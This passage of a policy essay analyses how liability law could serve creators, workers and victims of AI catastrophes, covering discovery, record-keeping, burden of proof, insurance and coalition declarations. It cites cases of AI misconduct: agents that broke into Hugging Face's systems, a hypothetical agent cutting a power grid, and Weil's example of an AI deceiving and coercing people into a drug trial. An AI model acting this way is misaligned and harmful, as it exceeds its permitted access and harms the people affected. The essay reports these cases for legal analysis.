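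Those amendments answer most of EFF's objection, because the developer would no longer have to work out who owns what and would search only for the works of people who came forward. EFF still opposed the bill two weeks later, and some technical problems remained. Zhao's method compares one file with another, but a registration number doesn't show what a picture looks like, and the bill did not let developers demand a copy good enough to train on. The illustrator could perhaps send a thumbnail, or a digital fingerprint she made from the picture on her own computer. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that any search loose enough to catch altered copies would also produce false matches. He is right, but a false match seems tolerable in a list that only helps someone decide whether to investigate further.

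EFF also argued that creators already have good access to the courts, since they and other rights holders have filed more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies. But that count mostly reflects people who could find a lawyer. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the artists in the room, unlike Taylor Swift, could not sue to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

The U.S. Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (TRAIN Act, 2025) would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer trained on their work. An owner would swear that she believed in good faith that the developer had done so. The clerk of any federal district court would then issue a subpoena for copies of the works or for records that identify them with certainty. No judge would assess her evidence first, although a court could punish a request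 made in bad faith. If the developer did not comply, the court would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise.

That presumption would help an obscure illustrator more than a famous author. In *Kadrey*, Meta did not dispute that it had copied the authors' books but still won on fair use, a defence the TRAIN Act would not change.

*Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training* (Office of Congresswoman Madeleine Dean) lists SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the record industry's trade association and the AFL-CIO's Department for Professional Employees among the act's endorsers. Four senators from both parties introduced the act in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. It was still a proposal in late November, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026), and it will lapse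 in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Another Senate bill, the CLEAR Act, would require developers to give notice, 30 days before a commercial release, of the copyrighted works they had used, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). That requirement could revive EFF's original objection, depending on how much detail the notice needs.

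### Test records, logs and adverse inference

The patient needs records of how the developer tested its model and what the model did. A company that should expect a lawsuit has to preserve relevant documents. If it loses electronic records, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were damaging (an adverse inference), but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, usually faces no penalty.

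The Future of Life Institute's bill would change this by requiring frontier developers to keep logs of model behaviour, safety test results, incident reports and records of who could override or shut down the model. The duty would last at least six years after deployment or release. If a developer couldn't produce the records, a court could draw an adverse inference without finding bad intent. A developer that had never run the tests would have no results to produce, so it could face the same inference. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers.

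The inference, however, applies only to whether the model was defective, not to whether it caused the harm, so missing logs would not help the patient prove whose agent attacked the grid. The six years run from deployment or release, and it is unclear whether either word covers a model the developer is only testing, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Logs also contain other people's confidential information. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the New York copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. The company objected that this broke its privacy promises to users, and the obligation ended that September. A six-year duty to keep logs would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, unless legislators limited it to certain records, such as those of the actions agents take on outside computers.

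### Malfunctions as evidence

Sometimes the accident itself is good evidence of a defect. If a new television bursts into flames while its owner is watching it, the fire may destroy the faulty part. Under the malfunction doctrine, many American courts will still let a jury infer that the set was defective.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar doctrine for negligence. It would apply when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect. The claimant could then take her case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, though the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate, since a person who broke into the company's systems would be committing a crime.

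A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers rarely have malfunctions. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and each careless developer's agents break into someone's computers ten times a year, compared with once a year for each careful developer's agents. The probability that a given break-in came from a careless developer is then 10/11, or about 91%. If each careful developer's agents instead break in eight times a year, the probability falls to 10/18, or about 56%, barely above the 50% that a civil claimant must exceed.

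A serious malfunction in a television is probably good evidence that the maker was careless. It may be weaker evidence against the developer of a frontier model, because nobody can reliably make these models work as intended. A jury that treated every serious malfunction as proof of carelessness would in effect impose strict liability. Ramakrishnan's proposal is therefore less of a compromise than it first appears, though juries might distinguish a bizarre failure from one that a basic test would have caught.

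The doctrine would not help if a criminal told an obedient model to attack the grid, and it would not identify the developer. If investigators could narrow the source to two companies' models, the patient might rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired towards a third and a pellet hit his eye. California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters had been careless, so the patient would probably have to show that both developers had been careless too.

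### Shifting the burden of proof in Europe

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but she can ask for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, according to a European Parliament summary. The law firm CMS expects that manufacturers will also have to prepare an understandable summary for her, which independent experts have usually done.

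Mondaq's *Defective by Design* sets out three situations in which a court will presume that the product was defective:

- the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage

Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a phrase National Law Review quoted from the draft. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. DataGuidance notes that national courts will decide case by case what is too complex. Under the directive's recitals, though, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to qualify. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, and courts can restrict access to documents and hearings to protect trade secrets.

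If the man with the oxygen concentrator lived in Lyon, and an agent his utility had bought cut his power during normal use, the developer would probably have to prove under the directive that its product was not defective. An older model would fall outside the directive unless the developer had since substantially modified it with an update. The directive would not help the illustrator or the claims handler, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not copied work or lost jobs.

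A second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, might have helped some workers. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). When the European Commission proposed it in 2022, one of its examples was a job applicant whom a recruitment system had discriminated against. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest bias, but the applicant may not be able to establish those facts without the software's records.

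### One record-keeping duty or several

The three groups need mostly different records, and developers do not hold all of them.

| Claimant | What she or he must find out | Most useful records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Whether the developer copied her pictures | Training files or fingerprints of them, with their sources | Developer and its data suppliers |
| Dismissed worker | Whether software chose her, and whom else it chose | Settings, scores and outcomes for all staff | Mainly the employer |
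| Patient | Whose agent caused the blackout, and whether the developer could have prevented it | Agent logs, test results and incident reports | Developer, deployer and utility |

A single list would therefore either leave someone out or become very long. The institute's list does not mention training data, so it would be little use to the illustrator, and the patient would have learned nothing about safety tests under AB 412. The worker mainly needs rules that bind employers. Since October 2025, California regulations have required employers to keep data from automated employment systems for four years.

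The groups could more easily share a procedure for obtaining records than a single list of records. A statute could require companies to keep specified records for a fixed period, let anyone with a plausible claim see the relevant ones before a full lawsuit, and create a presumption against a company that didn't have them. Legislators could write a separate list of records for each kind of harm. The shared procedure would help the groups more than a common standard of fault, because a creator and a blackout victim could both use it while suing under different laws.

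Creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates would still have to settle some conflicts over which records developers must keep. Creators often want developers to delete their work, but a preservation duty would make developers keep it. Anthropic, for example, agreed to destroy its pirated files as part of its settlement with authors. Storing fingerprints and a note of each file's source, instead of the files themselves, would mostly solve this. Logs are a harder problem for unions, because a detailed record of how employees use a model also shows how they spend their day. A union would have good reason to oppose a logging duty unless the statute also stopped employers from using the logs to monitor their staff.

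## Who pays, and whether they can

If an AI agent shuts down a power grid, at least three companies may share the blame: the developer that trained the model, the software firm that built the agent around it, and the utility that gave the agent access to its control systems. A claimant needs a defendant that is both legally responsible and able to pay. Creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates tend to pick different defendants, and the advocates have by far the most trouble finding one that can pay.

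Creators mostly sue developers and the companies that distribute their models. In the New York copyright litigation, authors and newspapers sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI, whose models Microsoft builds into its products. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets a singer sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to imitate people's voices or likenesses without permission. Catastrophic-risk advocates want to hold fewer companies liable. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make a few frontier developers pay for catastrophes and exempt most deployers. Unions mainly want to impose duties on employers, who are usually deployers.

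### What unions ask of employers

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, sets out its principles in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wants accountability for "AI companies and employers that harm workers", with penalties large enough to encourage safe design and compensate people for harm. It also says that harmful "AI systems" must be held liable. It presumably means the companies behind them, since the systems have no money, but it doesn't explain how developers and employers should share liability. For lost jobs, it asks for advance notice, income support, retraining and negotiation over new technology, rather than damages. It also backs creators' demand for consent and payment before training.

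The *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill written by Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, is much more specific. It would bar employers with at least 11 workers from relying exclusively on software when hiring, firing, disciplining or setting pay. An employer that used the software's output at all would have to test the system for accuracy and discrimination beforehand, arrange independent bias tests every year, and have an experienced human check each result. It would also have to explain the decision to the worker within seven days and let her appeal to someone else.

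A worker could sue for up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 per violation, or $10,000 to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. A union could sue in its own name. If the insurer let software pick 200 claims handlers for dismissal and nobody reviewed the list, it could owe $1 million to $4 million in statutory damages for one ordinary violation each, even if the dismissals were otherwise lawful. But if a manager reviewed the list and the insurer followed the other rules, the dismissed handlers would have no claim under the bill.

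Developers would mostly avoid liability because the bill's duties fall on employers. A software company that ran the selection itself might be an exception, since the bill counts as an employer anyone who acts "directly or indirectly" in an employer's interest towards its workers. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* used similar reasoning under existing discrimination law when she let the applicant sue Workday as an agent of the employers that had rejected him. A developer that only sold the insurer a general-purpose model would be much less involved in the decision. The bill has been in committee since December 2025, according to *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) on the legislative tracker LegiScan.

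California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, stops employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. The state's AFL-CIO federation sponsored it, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill. The same package makes employers disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025 because he thought it too broad and partly redundant, as Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reported. SB 7 relied on civil penalties, which public officials would have enforced.

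Other new California laws forbid displacement. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes how administrators can't replace California State University faculty with AI, and how public school employees must be human. A teacher probably prefers this to a right to sue, since she keeps her job. The claims handler, who works for a private insurer, has neither this protection nor a right to sue.

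### Dividing the bill between defendants

Suppose a blackout costs a hospital $10 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the utility and 10% to a start-up that built the agent. If each company is liable only for its own share and the start-up is bankrupt, the hospital loses $1 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which can then demand $3 million from the utility in a claim called contribution. The start-up's unpaid share falls on the other defendants instead of the hospital. Many states have restricted joint and several liability because it can leave a rich defendant paying for a poor one's mistakes.

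The ARCH Act would apply this rule only among frontier developers, which could then divide the bill by how much each contributed to the harm. The Act would give them no claim against a careless utility, although other state law might. Unions would have reason to dislike that arrangement, because in their members' cases the deployer is the employer. A statute could satisfy both groups by letting victims sue the developer and the deployer together and leaving the two companies to settle their shares between themselves.

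Contracts can change who ends up paying. If the utility has promised to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover whatever the developer has to pay, the patient can still sue the developer because he never signed that contract. But the utility then covers the developer's bill, so the developer has much less reason to test the model. The ARCH Act would void such promises.

In copyright, developers are often the ones making the promises. Several large developers offer to defend their business customers against infringement claims, which makes it safer for a company to buy a model trained on disputed material. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, disclosed uncapped indemnities. The ARCH Act would not affect promises that developers make to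 customers.

A more serious problem with the Act's wording is that it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. A liability insurance policy is such a contract, so the Act, read literally, would stop developers from insuring themselves against the catastrophes it makes them pay for. The drafters surely didn't intend this, and an express exception for insurance would fix it.

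### When the loss is larger than the company

The $20 million precaution in the earlier example is worth taking because it halves a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion blackout. Suppose the developer has only $10 billion. After a blackout, it would pay out all $10 billion and go bankrupt, leaving $40 billion of the victims' losses uncompensated. Its expected payment is $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The company therefore doesn't take the precaution, because it would spend $20 million to save $5 million.

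Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects negligence as well as strict liability, but to different degrees:

| Developer's assets | Expected liability the precaution saves under strict liability | Expected liability it saves under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
| $30 billion | $15 million | $30 million |
| $50 billion or more | $25 million | $50 million |

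Under strict liability, the developer needs $40 billion before the $20 million precaution pays for itself. Under negligence it needs only $20 billion, because taking reasonable care removes its liability instead of halving it. A developer with $30 billion would therefore be more careful under the weaker rule, which is awkward for supporters of strict liability. They can reply that negligence has this effect only if a court knows about the precaution and recognizes it as part of reasonable care, which courts often won't do with frontier models.

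The $10 billion figure is far too low for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand. A company with that much could pay for the $50 billion blackout, so it would have the full financial incentive to take the precaution. But the problem returns with larger disasters. If the same 1-in-1,000 risk were of a $1 trillion loss, halving it would be worth $500 million to the public but only about $65 million to a company that can lose at most $131 billion.

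Even that overstates what victims could collect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers would compete with victims for payment. A developer's shares would also collapse after a catastrophe, so it couldn't easily raise more money. When the Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 over wildfires, it settled with victims partly in its own stock. A developer's shareholders would lose their investment but wouldn't normally owe anything more.

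Creators and catastrophe victims could compete for the same money. If a developer with $30 billion owed $15 billion to rights holders and $45 billion to blackout victims, a bankruptcy court would generally pay both at the same rate, here 50 cents on the dollar. A large copyright judgment a year earlier would leave less for the blackout victims. Unions have much less reason to worry about this, since a big insurer can easily pay $20,000 to a dismissed worker.

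### Weil's punitive damages

The punitive damages Weil proposes for smaller accidents would make developers pay in advance for risks he calls uninsurable. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he describes these as disasters so large that a court could not enforce an award for the damage.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The accident is limited, but it reveals that the developer released a system whose goals it had misjudged. A patient who sued would receive ordinary compensation plus a share of punitive damages, S:

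S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from training and releasing the system.
- CP is the patient's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the system causes.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against this patient's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving her expected injury halves the larger risk, EP is 1. If it reduces the larger risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
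- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harm.

Suppose N is $600 million and the trial causes $20 million of compensable harm. Half of the harm falls on patients whom the system coerced, where the elasticity is 1, and half on patients who received a wrong dose because of an ordinary software bug, where it is 0.2. The average elasticity is therefore 0.6. A coerced patient with a $500,000 injury, or 0.025 of the total harm, would get $600 million × 0.025 × (1 ÷ 0.6), or $25 million in punitive damages. A patient with an equally costly injury from the bug would get $5 million. If every patient sued, the awards would total $600 million.

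A developer that merely reduces the number of small accidents still pays the same total in punitive damages, so it can lower that total only by making catastrophe less likely. The exception is a developer that prevents every small accident. Nobody can sue it, so it pays nothing, however dangerous its system remains. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to elasticity. That helps steer effort towards preventing the right accidents, but a developer with no small accidents would still pay nothing.

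Juries already estimate compensatory damages, but estimating N would be new to them. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the probability that the system could take it and the probability that it would. If those were 1% and 0.1%, the risk from that route would be 1 in 100,000. The jury would have to use what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, and ignore that an accident later happened. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the award would differ by the same factor.

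Damages can also exceed what the developer can pay. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At the transport officials' figure of $13 million a life, 8 billion deaths come to about $104 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $104 billion. Anthropic could just about pay that, but a smaller company couldn't, and it would ignore any part of the award beyond its assets, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve.

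American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The coerced patient's punitive award is 50 times her compensatory damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, a group that would include nearly everyone a catastrophe threatens. Legislators can't overrule either decision. They could perhaps make the developer pay a public fund for the risk after an accident, though that would look more like a regulatory charge than a tort award.

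### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of one of his talks. If a developer needed $50 billion of cover to release its model, and the insurer could check its precautions, the $20 million of testing would cut a fair premium by about $25 million. The developer would pay for the testing even if it had only $10 billion of its own. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, testing would cut the premium by $5 million and the developer would skip it, as it would without insurance. Legislators would also have to let policies cover punitive damages, which states including California and New York generally forbid.

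All this assumes someone will sell the insurance. In October 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that people familiar with OpenAI's policy disagreed over whether its coverage reached $300 million, but agreed that it fell far short of potential claims. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers didn't yet have "enough capacity" to cover model providers. He thought insurers could not afford a mistake that turned into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

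Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second case.

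Insurers have mostly responded by withdrawing cover. From January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers preparing to exclude more AI risk. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, wrote that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked theirs. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses cover. In 2025, however, Armilla, a start-up, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning AI tools.

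These exclusions matter most to deployers, since ordinary businesses buy general liability policies. An uninsured clinic that uses a faulty model may be unable to pay an injured patient, who then has more reason to pursue the developer. A clinic large enough to negotiate also has more reason to demand an indemnity from the developer.

Developers also have trouble getting enough insurance. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, Sellers reported. The company also warned investors that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If that is right, a law requiring full coverage would amount to a ban on the most dangerous models. Some catastrophic-risk advocates would welcome that. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance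 Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by contrast, wants the government to help build an insurance market to speed up the use of AI. The ARCH Act doesn't require insurance, so its strict liability would have the least effect on developers with the least money.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear accident and companies wouldn't build reactors without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a public guarantee and a limit on liability. Over time, Congress replaced most of the guarantee with payments from the industry. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With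 roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest.

A similar pool for AI would make compensation more reliable. If five frontier developers each promised $5 billion after an accident at any of them, victims could count on $25 billion even if the company at fault had nothing left. But the pool would do little to deter carelessness. The careless developer would lose only its own $5 billion, so the $20 million precaution would save it just $2.5 million. The precaution would save its four rivals $10 million together, which might encourage them to watch it closely. Nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

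Reactors also need a licence from a federal regulator, and that licensing does far more for safety than the operators' limited liability. A Price-Anderson Act for AI without such a regulator would protect developers from ruin while leaving the public with most of the risk above the cap. Catastrophic-risk advocates should want the pool only if it comes with licensing or has no cap.

### Licences, injunctions and deleted models

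Payment is often enough to satisfy a creator. In October 2025, for example, Universal Music settled its copyright suit against Udio, a music generator, and the two agreed to build a licensed service together. But a licence doesn't help someone worried about catastrophe, because the developer pays more and trains the same model it would have trained anyway.

An injunction could interest both groups because it stops the conduct. Federal copyright law also allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and in its 2023 complaint *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. Deleting models has some precedent. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The *Bartz* settlement let Anthropic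 keep its models.

A court would be reluctant to go as far as the *Times* asked. It would first have to accept that a model is an infringing copy, and judges in Munich and London have disagreed about that. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a winning claimant who wants an injunction must also show that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the injunction wouldn't harm the public interest. Creators cite the licensing market to defeat fair use, but that market also suggests that money would be adequate. A developer could also argue that an injunction would harm the public because hospitals and schools depend on its model.

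Suppose a court ordered a developer to delete its model. If losing the model would cost the developer $2 billion and the authors would accept $300 million to let it survive, both sides would gain from a settlement, and few authors could responsibly refuse one. The injunction would then have raised the price of a licence and left the model running. Catastrophic-risk advocates couldn't object, because they wouldn't be parties to the case. They would need a separate right to seek an injunction over safety, or a public official who could seek one and had no reason to give it up for money.

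Deletion would also be a crude safety measure. A court would select a model for deletion because of what its developer copied, and a harmless image generator might infringe more than a system that can hack a power grid. The developer could then train an equally capable replacement on licensed text. If anyone had already published or stolen the weights, those copies would remain. Deletion might still cause some delay, which advocates of a slowdown would value, but the authors would be using up their strongest bargaining leverage to provide it.

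Licensing could even divide the groups. A songwriter who gets a share of a developer's revenue rather than a flat fee earns more as the developer grows, and would lose income if a court or regulator paused its next model on safety grounds.

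## Declarations, letters and lawsuits the groups have joined

Despite their conflicting interests, creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates have signed several of the same texts since 2024. These range from letters about a single bill to a declaration of 33 principles, and some contain no demand for liability.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. This was a negligence standard, but only the state's attorney general, not victims, could have sued over a breach.

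If a breach caused injury or damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the developer's spending on computing power to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster. The attorney general's power to seek damages and injunctions would have mattered more. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers, much as the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would.

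SB 1047 did not deal with copying or digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 actors and producers still urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The actors and producers argued in their letter that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction". Government Technology listed Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and Shonda Rhimes among the signatories, along with SAG-AFTRA's president and its chief negotiator. The Service Employees International Union and California's labour federation also backed the bill.

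Several organisations backed both groups' demands in a letter of September 19, 2024, which asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, the bill that made developers publish summaries of their training data. He signed AB 2013 that month, along with two bills SAG-AFTRA wanted on digital copies of performers. But on September 29 he vetoed SB 1047, the bill catastrophic-risk advocates cared about most, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

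SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, imposes no duty of reasonable care. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Nobody can sue under it for harm caused by a model. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the law.

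SB 53 may still help claimants indirectly. Suppose a developer promised in its published framework that staff would watch its agents' logs overnight, but nobody did on the night of the blackout. A lawyer for the man with the oxygen concentrator could argue that the developer itself considered this precaution reasonable.

### Preemption and immunity in 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' organisations, wrote to Senate leaders in protest. The Trichordist's *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill* called the ban "a safe harbor on steroids". Its most practical objection was that if states couldn't make developers disclose their training material, artists might never be able to show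 that anyone had copied their work. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Even under a ban on state AI laws, a family suing over a chatbot could argue that their claim rested on ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone. But Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a true safe harbour that June. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors their models make while a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional is using them to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation and the specification that guides the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection.

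Suppose a doctor asks a model for a child's dose and it gives an adult's. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the parents could sue only the doctor, even if the developer had been careless in testing the model. The argument for this is that the doctor can check the answer and carries malpractice insurance, and the argument against it is that the developer would have much less reason to prevent the mistake. The bill would not affect the novelist's copyright claim, and it probably wouldn't apply to the attack on the power grid, since no professional was using the agent to serve a client. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

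Later in 2025, members of Congress considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, asked them not to. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organised the letter, warned in *250+ Orgs to Congress* that Americans would be "totally unable" to hold AI companies accountable. That was an exaggeration, because federal copyright law and probably much of ordinary tort law would have survived. But a ban could have blocked new state liability statutes, and the signatories' examples of harm ranged from high rents to biological weapons, so nearly every group had something to lose. Congress left the ban out in December. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, although an order cannot repeal them.

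### Liability in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 a coalition of religious, conservative, progressive and labour organisations met in New Orleans to ratify principles they had drafted in earlier workshops. Hardin (2026) announced the result on March 4 in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) warns in its preamble of a race to replace people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. The last of its five parts concerns companies' responsibility.

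Its main liability clause would make developers and deployers liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do, and for inadequate safety controls. Product liability already covers defects, and fraud and consumer law cover many misrepresentations. The third ground is less clear, because a court could read "inadequate" to mean unreasonable, which would be a negligence standard, or to mean that the controls failed to prevent the harm, which would be close to strict liability. This vagueness probably made signing easier, since the Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophes and many of its partners have never taken a position on it. The clause also leaves open how a developer and a deployer should divide liability, and the ARCH Act and the unions differ on this.

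The same clause calls for lawsuit deadlines that account for slow harms. Many states give an injured person only two or three years to sue, which may be too short when an injury builds up gradually.

Another clause would stop companies from using AI as a "liability shield". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a grieving passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the tribunal awarded the passenger about C$650. The Declaration's opposition to legal personhood for AI serves the same purpose, because companies could otherwise shift liability to a system with no money to compensate the victim. The clause would also prevent the claims handler's insurer from blaming the software if the insurer dismissed her unlawfully.

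Several other principles would affect liability:

- Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children. The wording doesn't require recklessness or even carelessness, so it is potentially harsher than the civil clause.
- After an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. Keeping logs would help with the second question. It might not answer the first, since developers often can't explain why a model acted as it did.
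- An AI system doing the work of a therapist, doctor, lawyer or financial adviser would have to meet the duties that the law imposes on those professions. This could help families in chatbot cases. Judge Conway found no authority in *Garcia* for a special relationship between the company and the boy who died.
- AI companies should not receive government bailouts. Read strictly, this might rule out a taxpayer guarantee like the one in the original Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents.

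The Declaration does not mention copyright, consent to training or payment for training. The closest principle would let people delete their personal data from training sets, but a published novel is not obviously personal data. The Declaration also does not propose compensation for lost jobs. It calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly" and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but the claims handler could not sue under either principle. The liability clauses mostly fit the cases of the man with the oxygen concentrator and the families of people harmed by chatbots.

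### The signatories and the poll

The unions that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and SAG-AFTRA, which also represents creators. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association signed, as did the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation, Fairly Trained, certifies AI models trained without unlicensed work. The list of organisations does not include the Writers Guilds or the Authors Guild. The catastrophic-risk advocates who signed include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Megan Garcia also signed.

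The signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles. In a comment attached to its endorsement, Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, strongly supported the general vision but wrote that some provisions on liability frameworks "will need elaboration" before they could become policy. This seems fair, given how much the main clause leaves open, and other signatories may have felt the same.

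The Future of Life Institute also sponsored an online poll on the principles, which surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on February 19 and 20. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 72% preferred a statement that AI builders must be responsible for harms, with clear safety standards and honest reporting. Another 15% preferred to focus accountability on "real negligence and fraud", with light oversight and safe harbours. Respondents also rated each principle separately, and 73% agreed that developers and deployers should be liable for defects, misrepresentation and inadequate safety controls.

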